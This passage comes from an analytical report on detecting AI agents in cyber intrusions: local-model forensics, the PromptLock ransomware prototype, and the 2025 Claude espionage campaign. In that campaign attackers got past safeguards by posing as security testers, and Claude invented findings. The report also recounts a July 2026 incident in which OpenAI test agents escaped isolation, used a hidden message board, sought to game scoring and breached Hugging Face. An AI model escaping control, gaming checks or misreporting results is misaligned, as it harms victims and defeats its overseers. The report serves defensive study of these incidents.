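| Download of several gigabytes | Network logs, with the address it came from | As long as the company keeps the logs |
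| Weights file | Security software that logs new files, or a search of the disk | Until someone deletes the file |
| Local model server | The list of running programs and the ports they listen on | While the server runs |
| Memory and processor load | The operating system's current readings, which the company must collect if it wants a history | While the model is loaded or writing |

The weights file is the most useful of these because it stays on the disk between runs, so a search can find it even when an hourly scan misses the agent.

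A search can also identify the model. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined the traces that three popular programs for running local models leave on Windows and Linux. Ollama is a server that other programs can call, LM Studio is a desktop chat application, and llama.cpp is the engine inside both, which people can also run from the command line. All three use a file format called GGUF, whose opening section lists the model's design, its number of parameters and how much they were rounded. Ollama also stores a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each part of a model, so an investigator can show exactly which model was on the machine.

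Murtuza then tested how much of a conversation an investigator could recover. He entered the same ten prompts on each of six set-ups (three programs on two operating systems), shut the machines down normally and searched copies of their disks. From LM Studio he recovered every prompt and reply, with times and the name of the model. From Ollama he recovered every prompt typed at the command line, but no replies. From llama.cpp he recovered prompts included in the command that started the program, but prompts typed into a running session did not appear in the history files. An investigator would have to look for those in a copy of the machine's memory taken while the program was running, or in the swap file, where the operating system puts data that doesn't fit in memory.

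These results come from single versions of the programs, on clean machines, with an investigator who knew what to search for. A person also typed the prompts, whereas an agent calls the model through a programming interface. Ollama's prompt history leaves out such calls. Its server log can show when they happened, but includes their text only if detailed logging is on. LM Studio keeps a separate record of every request, including those from scripts, though Murtuza didn't measure how much of an agent's run he could rebuild from it.

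A local model can reveal more to the machine's owner than a hosted one. With a hosted model, the company can read the agent's prompts only if the scaffold logs them. With LM Studio, the company might find the prompts, the replies and copies of the documents the clerk attached. Murtuza warns that such records may include medical or financial details unrelated to the investigation. That is a reason to start with the weights file and read conversations only when there is a specific need.

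### PromptLock

The best-documented malicious program built around an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is PromptLock. The Slovak security company ESET (2025) found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal in August 2025 and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program sends prompts stored in its file to gpt-oss-20b through Ollama's interface. The model returns short scripts, which the program runs to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them.

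ESET never saw PromptLock in an attack. In early September, it added that the samples closely resembled the prototype Raz and colleagues built at New York University. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, PromptLock was the university's research prototype, not actual malware.

PromptLock doesn't download the model, as iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* explains. An attacker would connect it to a server that runs the model somewhere else, so ESET's description of the program as using the model "locally" is easy to misread. The test victims in the NYU experiments had 4 to 8 GB of memory, too little for the model's 14 GB of weights. Raz and colleagues therefore also ran the model on another machine, with two large graphics processors. The prototype is about 10 MB, and including the weights would have made it about 1,400 times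 larger.

PromptLock therefore does not run its model locally in the strict sense. *AI Meets Ransomware*, Dongaonkar's analysis for the security company SonicWall, describes another variation, in which one machine in the victim's network runs the model and the others connect to it. Each arrangement removes only some of the evidence.

| Where the model runs | Connection that carries the model calls | Where the weights are | Who besides the attacker can cut the program off from its model |
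|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's servers | From the victim to the provider | With the provider | The provider, or the victim's network team |
| A server that the attacker controls | From the victim to that server | On that server | The victim's network team, by blocking the address |
| Another machine in the victim's network | Between the victim's own machines | On that machine | The victim's network team |
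| The same machine | None outside the machine | On the victim's disk | Anyone who can stop the model or delete its weights |

An attacker who avoids commercial providers gains the most from the second arrangement. No provider can cancel the program's key, and the victim's machine does no heavy computation. But the program must still connect to its model over the network, so a company that allows its servers to contact only approved addresses would block that connection.

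Raz and colleagues also recorded network, processor and disk activity during one run on a simulated company server. The program found nine of the ten sensitive files planted there and encrypted all nine. Network traffic rose and fell with the calls to the model and stayed below 30 KB per second. Processor and disk activity were mostly low. The researchers conclude that this kind of ransomware avoids the bursts of activity that security software looks for.

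The recording doesn't fully support that conclusion. Encrypting nine files takes little work, so an ordinary program that chose the same nine would also have been quiet. The researchers plotted only the 15 most frequent kinds of request that the program made to the operating system. File writes weren't among them, although the program had overwritten all nine files, so the low readings partly reflect what the researchers plotted. They also didn't run any commercial security product during the attack. Known copies of PromptLock are easy to recognise because ESET has added it to its detection list.

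The same experiments support one defence that doesn't depend on where the model runs. Raz and colleagues suggest planting decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. In their tests, the 120-billion-parameter model picked out 69% of the sensitive files. If it picked decoys at the same rate, and chose each file independently, there would be a 97% chance that it picked at least one of three decoys (1 − 0.31³). On simulated industrial controllers, where it picked out only 48% of the sensitive files, the chance would be 86%.

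### A model small enough for the victim's machine

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) examines the case that PromptLock avoids, in which the model is small enough to run on the victim's own machine. It considers a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a computer from a distance, with a local model in place of the human operator. Two of the researchers, Lovelace and Berryman, also wrote the study of penetration-testing agents described earlier.

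The group tested only the loop in which the model reads results, picks an action and tries again; it didn't build the trojan. An 8-billion-parameter model, running in LM Studio on the researchers' own computer, directed attacks on Metasploitable2, a practice machine designed to be easy to break into. Ordinary software scanned the target, ranked the services it found (programs that accept network connections), blocked unsuitable commands and checked whether each attempt had succeeded.

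Over three runs, the agent attempted 55 tasks, one for each service in each run, and completed six, on the same two services every time. For both, the scan had pointed to a single obvious action. The agent failed on every service where it had to work out the next step from several pieces of evidence. It chose tools that didn't suit the service, misread the output or reworded a command that had already failed. Such repeated failures can alert a defender.

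You et al. point out that even the two successes may not have depended on the model. Their software had already ranked one of the two services highest, so a simple program working down the list might have broken into both. The researchers did not test such a program. Walkthroughs for Metasploitable have also been online since about 2010, so the model may have been recalling a solution from its training data.

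The study says little about how visible such a program would be on a victim's machine. The researchers recorded at most 0.31% of processor capacity and 47 MB of memory, but those readings cover only the container that held the control software. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would take about 85 times as much memory. You and colleagues expect the model's own load to be "far more conspicuous", but they did not measure it, and they did not test the system against any security product. (Canale and Soulis didn't measure it either, because their synthetic agents used no real model.)

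You and colleagues argue that a success rate of about one in ten could still be dangerous, because an attacker can repeat the attempt on thousands of machines at almost no cost. In their results, however, the attack succeeded every time on two services and never on the others, so one in ten is not the chance of success on each service. Repeating the attack on the same machine would have gained nothing, and a campaign would succeed only against machines with similarly exposed services, which are also the easiest targets for ordinary automated attacks.

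### Size against competence

The small models that an attacker can easily hide on a victim's machine are also the least competent. Two other 8-billion-parameter models fell far behind larger ones on long tasks: Qwen3 8B in PlanBench-XL and Llama 3.1 8B on Khanal and colleagues' document tasks.

The ransomware experiments show a similar gap between models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, though not on every task. Raz and colleagues found that the smaller model recognised nearly as many sensitive files (63%, against 69%) but usually made mistakes when writing encryption code. Its code ran in eight cases and followed the standard in only one of them, while the larger model's code always followed it. Such mistakes can make files unrecoverable even for the attacker, so the smaller model can do more lasting damage.

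The larger model was worse at one stage because it often refused to write code to print the contents of sensitive files. The 120-billion-parameter model succeeded in 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the type of machine, and the smaller one in 90% to 100%. A larger model with weaker safeguards would avoid this problem but still need 65 GB of space.

The trade-off is weaker on some machines than on others. A 35 GB model doesn't fit in the memory of most office laptops, but it may fit on an engineer's workstation with large graphics cards, where heavy processor load is also normal. Defenders therefore need to consider what a machine is used for when they judge a weights file on it.

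### Better small models

Small models are improving, so an attacker can get a more capable model in the same number of gigabytes. Apple's graders compared its 2026 on-device model, which has 3 billion parameters, with the previous year's model of the same size. They preferred the new model's reply on 45.6% of prompts and the old one's on 23.3%. The prompts tested general text tasks, such as following instructions, and better replies don't guarantee better work over 20 steps. For tasks that require an agent to use tools, Apple relies on its most capable server model.

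Apple has also found a way to run a large model without keeping all of it in memory. Its more powerful on-device model has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model would take 10 GB, while the active part would take 0.5 to 2 GB. The rest stays in flash storage, where the device also keeps its files. Earlier models of this kind choose a new set of parameters for every token, and flash is too slow to load a new set that often. Apple's model chooses a set when it reads the prompt and updates it only occasionally.

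If such designs spread, memory use will become a weaker clue, because a large model will occupy no more memory than a small one. The weights will still take up the same space on disk. For now, Apple's design runs only on its most capable chips.

### Models that come with the device

A large weights file is also becoming less unusual, because browsers and operating systems now install their own models. Google's Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano, a small model that helps detect scams and write text. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and then downloads a version with about 2 billion or about 4 billion parameters. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that the file was over 4 GB on the reporter's computer. Android Authority puts the size at 3 to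 4 GB and adds that Chrome downloads the file again if the user deletes it.

The file is about as large as an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the size You and colleagues tested. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, Chrome has installed its model on 9,000 of them, and employees have put unapproved models on another 20. A rule that flags every laptop with a new file of over 3 GB would raise 9,020 alarms, of which 20 (0.2%) would be for unapproved models. Network volume is no better a clue, because Google resends the complete model with every update. Updating 9,000 laptops at 4 GB each takes 36 TB of downloads.

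The company can remove most of these false alarms by checking a file's location and hash as well as its size. Chrome's model sits in Chrome's own folder, and its hash should match the one on other laptops with the same version. A GGUF file in an employee's download folder, open in an unapproved program, is much more suspicious. The company will need to update its list of expected hashes whenever Google releases a new model.

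Windows includes a model called Phi Silica. On Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for running models, Windows manages the model. On other PCs with a suitable graphics processor, Microsoft says that Windows downloads it on demand and the user can remove it in the settings. At launch, Phi Silica generated about 27 tokens per second, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica*. That is about twice the limit calculated above for a 4 GB model on an ordinary laptop.

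A program using one of these built-in models would not need to bring its own weights, so a search for new files would miss it. The malware QUIETVAULT already uses AI tools that it finds on the victim's machine. The built-in models are small, however, and Microsoft describes Phi Silica's uses as understanding, summarising and rewriting text and producing short passages. Chrome may also delete its model when disk space runs low, even mid-session, which would interrupt an agent built on it.

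The suppliers of these models also control access to them, which gives defenders something to check. Microsoft requires an application to have a "package identity", a registration that ties it to a named package, before it can call the Windows models, and a home-made Python script normally has none. A company that doesn't need Chrome's model can disable it by policy. Chrome then deletes the file, so a 4 GB weights file on an office laptop becomes unusual again.

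## Do an agent's mistakes give it away?

A weights file or a connection to a provider can show that an agent is present, and its mistakes might too. In the tests described earlier, agents repeated commands that had already failed, called the wrong tools and pursued approaches that didn't work. An intruder's agent that did this on a company's network would produce failed sign-ins, error messages and attempts to connect to unresponsive machines. Security tools already record such events, so an unreliable agent should be easier to catch.

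An agent's mistakes may not give it away. Retrying takes an agent little time or effort, so it can fail hundreds of times and still reach its goal before anyone responds. Harmless software also fails throughout the day. Scripts use expired passwords or look for servers that have moved, and the clerk's agent sends rows to the database with dates in the wrong format. Agents are also becoming more capable, and one that rarely fails would leave defenders few failures to notice.

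### How many failures it takes

Suppose an intruder's agent retries each step until it works. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *q* of raising an alert that someone acts on. The agent then finishes the step before anyone catches it with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). Its probability of finishing a 20-step intrusion uncaught is that number raised to the power 20.

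| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average failures in 20 steps | Finishes uncaught if 1% of failures lead to action | Finishes uncaught if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 18% | 84% |
| 50% | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 95% | 1 | 99% | 99.9% |

Failures give away a bad agent to an attentive defender, but they hardly matter for a good one. The small agent from You and colleagues is closest to the first row, though retries would not have helped it.

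Counting failures by machine works better than raising alerts on individual failures. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and each records 100 harmless failures a day. If 1% of failures raised an alert, the security team would get 10,000 false alarms a day, and the worst agent in the table would add about two real ones. But 180 failures in an hour from one laptop would stand out against the usual four. The count is less useful when an attack is spread over many machines, or when the laptop belongs to a developer whose approved coding agent also fails a lot and behaves much like the intruder.

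The calculation also assumes that someone acts on an alert as soon as it arrives. In two well-documented intrusions, that was far from what happened.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that took the agents one to four hours.

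Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that these errors exposed the campaign. The company says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It also says that at the peak the agents made several requests per second, a rate no human operator could match. An agent that made no errors would have shown the same volume and speed of activity.

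An agent that tries an invented password could still leave a trace at the target, because the system will refuse the sign-in. But a single refused sign-in looks like an employee's typing error. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and mentions none that had reported a problem first.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them. It does not say when the operation began, so how long the attackers went unnoticed is unknown. Agents that need a few hours for each stage could complete many stages in ten days, although the attackers were losing accounts during that time.

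### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents broke into the systems behind Hugging Face, a website where people publish models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but the company didn't know which model the system used. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

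Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its security system uses language models to sort through alerts and records, and the company says that correlating several signals revealed the break-in. It doesn't say what the signals were or at what hour it detected the intrusion.

Other dates limit how long the delay could have been. According to OpenAI, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's later and longer account, puts their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The agents therefore had access for nearly 58 hours. Hugging Face's own figure is "roughly two and a half days", in a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical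 timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI calculates that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Someone at Hugging Face would have had to respond during Saturday night to prevent that.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the company as saying that most of them "failed" and "went nowhere". The intrusion still continued past the Saturday, which suggests that failures don't reliably give agents away.

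Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, as noze reports from the longer account. But the system didn't rate them as serious enough, and nothing combined them while the agents were spreading. This seems to contradict the first disclosure, according to which correlating signals revealed the attack. Most likely, the signals were connected late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

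Hugging Face also could not have seen all 17,600 actions at the time. It recovered them afterwards from logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox. By noze's daily figures, 4,914 of them (28%) date from 9 and 10 July, when the agents were mostly setting up their communications and looking around, and had not yet taken anything from Hugging Face's production systems. Some of the later failures may have happened on other companies' machines, where Hugging Face could not have seen them.

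The agents' pace was not unusual for a large website either. On the busiest day, 11 July, they performed 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. The attackers in Anthropic's case made several requests per second at their peak. A rule based on speed alone is therefore much less useful here.

### Failures that hinder the defender

Failed actions can also make a defender's work harder. Hugging Face said that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in Forlini). The company had to separate real damage from decoy activity across more than 17,000 events. It used language-model agents for the analysis, which took hours instead of the days people would usually have needed.

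The clean-up was extensive for a similar reason. SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a security course page, says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because pieces of code from OpenAI's benchmark were scattered about and the team could not tell them from real rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder's access. The page adds that an attacking agent does not tire of failed attempts and leaves partly invented evidence.

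The agents were careful with destructive commands. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's written account, said every such command they sent to the company's cloud services was a request to simulate the action without performing it. An alarm triggered only by deleted files or stopped servers would not have gone off.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI was better placed than Hugging Face to notice the agents because they were running on OpenAI's computers. Its technical report, published in August, lists several earlier signs.

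| Date in 2026 | The sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep | Responders traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service that supplies software packages to agents went down under their activity | Responders took it offline, closed the routes they had found and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
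| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

Noisy activity exposed the agents twice. The first time, the tool caught a port sweep, which tries many possible entry points on a network to see which ones respond. Most of these attempts fail, and monitoring is supposed to catch such dead ends. The second time, sheer volume caused the July outage. Responders found that agents in the hacking test were responsible for both incidents.

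They then underestimated what they had found. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, but a hacking test is supposed to produce this kind of activity, so there was an obvious innocent explanation. By 5 July the agents had held administrator rights on the package service for nine days. OpenAI closed that route, but on 8 July, about a day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The people leading the incident response had not understood what the message board meant.

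Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The alert that stopped the agents came from a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own systems, not from the Hugging Face break-in. It came eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI describes the requests as unusual but doesn't say whether they failed. On 17 July the company had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. It connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found.

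The victim noticed the agents within two and a half days, while OpenAI, which was running them, took nine days to realise what they had done. OpenAI's account of its own response is mostly uncorroborated. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's internal process.

### Being stuck as a warning sign

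The agents in the test had to exploit known software flaws, some of which could not be exploited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with an impossible task, which is a more useful clue than failed commands. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

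OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

The attack grew out of a mistake. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the code that counts as a correct answer. They didn't use it, because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scoring worked, and an agent that already knew might have cheated quietly without going there.

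A long run without progress might therefore make a better warning than a failed command. Whoever runs the agent can see it, though the eventual victim can't. It would also raise many false alarms. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the tasks were evenly divided among them, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. At most 1,200 agents used the message board, so at least 73% of the alarms would have been for agents that never used it. A company that can pause a test could still manage that rate, and the alarms would have pointed it to the right place before the break-in.

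The clerk could use the same sign on a small scale. An invoice agent that has taken 60 steps on a 20-step task is worth checking, whether or not it has done anything wrong.

### What the provider can see

A provider receives the full text of an agent's work, so Anthropic could connect activity against about 30 organisations in the 2025 campaign. If the agents carried out three actions per second, divided evenly among 30 targets, each target would have seen one action every ten seconds, while Anthropic would have seen them all.

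Hugging Face, by contrast, could follow the intruders through its systems in detail but could not tell whether they used a hosted model or one with downloadable weights. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes this contrast, and describes OpenAI as supplying the part of the story that Hugging Face couldn't. For four days after the disclosure, each company held only part of the evidence. Comparing credentials then settled the matter within a day.

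A provider may also be able to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI now has other models examine this text for signs of cheating or breaking out. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A second system, which reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested.

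Both claims depend on hindsight. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the improved version should be expected to catch it. The company also gives no false positive rate, and in a hacking test even harmless runs are full of reasoning about breaking into things, which could trigger false alarms. With 20,000 agents and a false positive rate of 1%, staff would get 200 false alarms. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes, so each false alarm would take up their time or interrupt harmless work. Still, reading an agent's reasoning avoids the main weakness of counting its failures, because a capable agent that makes no errors still has to work out what to do next.

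The text alone does not reveal its purpose. The attackers in 2025 got past Anthropic's safeguards by telling Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Ten months later, when Hugging Face staff submitted the intruders' commands to models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights.

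A provider also sees only its own customers. Anthropic acknowledges that it can monitor only activity on Claude, so it could no longer observe a group that switched to a competitor's model or a local one.

Providers find a good deal of misuse within those limits. Malpedia's catalogue entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also lists Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, with 37 designations for groups or operations. The entry doesn't show how many of them used agents or which signal exposed each one.

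### Making dead ends count

The most direct way to detect an agent from its dead ends is to plant decoys, which can be servers, credentials, or files like those Raz and colleagues suggested planting against ransomware. Harmless programs often fail but should almost never touch a decoy, so one contact is a stronger warning sign than hundreds of refused sign-ins. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among the signals it has been adding since July.

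Suppose an intruder's agent finds 100 credentials, three of which are decoys, and tries some of them at random.

| Credentials tried | Chance of trying at least one decoy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 100% |

An agent that tries everything will be caught, even if each attempt is technically perfect, while one that goes straight to the right credential will usually escape detection. The agents in July were thorough. One of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could change files on the platform, and shared all the credentials with the other agents. If one of the 14 had been a decoy, it would have alerted Hugging Face on 10 July, the day before the break-in.

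This affects the argument that better agents will be harder to detect. A more reliable agent makes fewer errors per step, but it may also attempt more. The unreleased model behind most of the July activity was trained to be persistent and rarely gave up on a task. Such agents can become both more reliable and easier to detect, provided the defender monitors what they access as well as their errors.

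A decoy reveals that it has a visitor but not whether the visitor is a language model, because a person or an ordinary script would set it off in the same way. This hardly matters to most defenders, since they need to investigate any visitor to a decoy.

### Measuring success and detection together

Neither intrusion can show how an agent's reliability affects its chance of being caught, because each is a single case that somebody eventually noticed, and the agents that nobody noticed are missing from the record. The small-model test by You and colleagues and the ransomware test by Raz and colleagues can't show this either, because neither included a security product.

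An experiment to settle the question would measure success and detection in the same runs. Researchers would build an isolated copy of a company network with ordinary monitoring tools and fill it with harmless activity, including approved agents that make mistakes. Before any attack, they would use this activity alone to set an alarm threshold that kept false alarms to a number a security team could handle. Then agents of varying reliability would attempt the same intrusion many times. For each run, the researchers would record whether the agent succeeded, how many of its actions failed, and whether an alarm came before or after the agent reached its goal.

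Models differ in more than reliability, so the comparison would be cleaner if the researchers also varied one model's error rate directly. They could limit its retries, or make some of its tools fail at random, as Rabanser and colleagues did in their reliability tests. If detection rose with the error rate, failures would be giving the agent away. If detection depended more on the total number of actions, an improving agent would remain detectable as long as it kept exploring.

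To distinguish reliably between an agent that is caught 60% of the time and one that is caught 40% of the time, the researchers would need about 95 runs of each. This assumes the usual standard of a 5% risk of a false result and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The chance of an alarm at each step the agent attempts is a fairer measure than the overall detection rate, which could make a weak agent appear stealthier than a strong one. An agent that fails at the second step has few chances to set off an alarm, while a successful one is exposed to every monitor on the way.

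The experiment should also include the people who receive the alerts. In June, OpenAI's tool detected the port sweep, but the staff let the test continue. In July, Hugging Face's tools raised alerts during a weekend, but the agents continued until Monday. An experiment that stopped measuring at the first alert would have counted both as successes for the defender.
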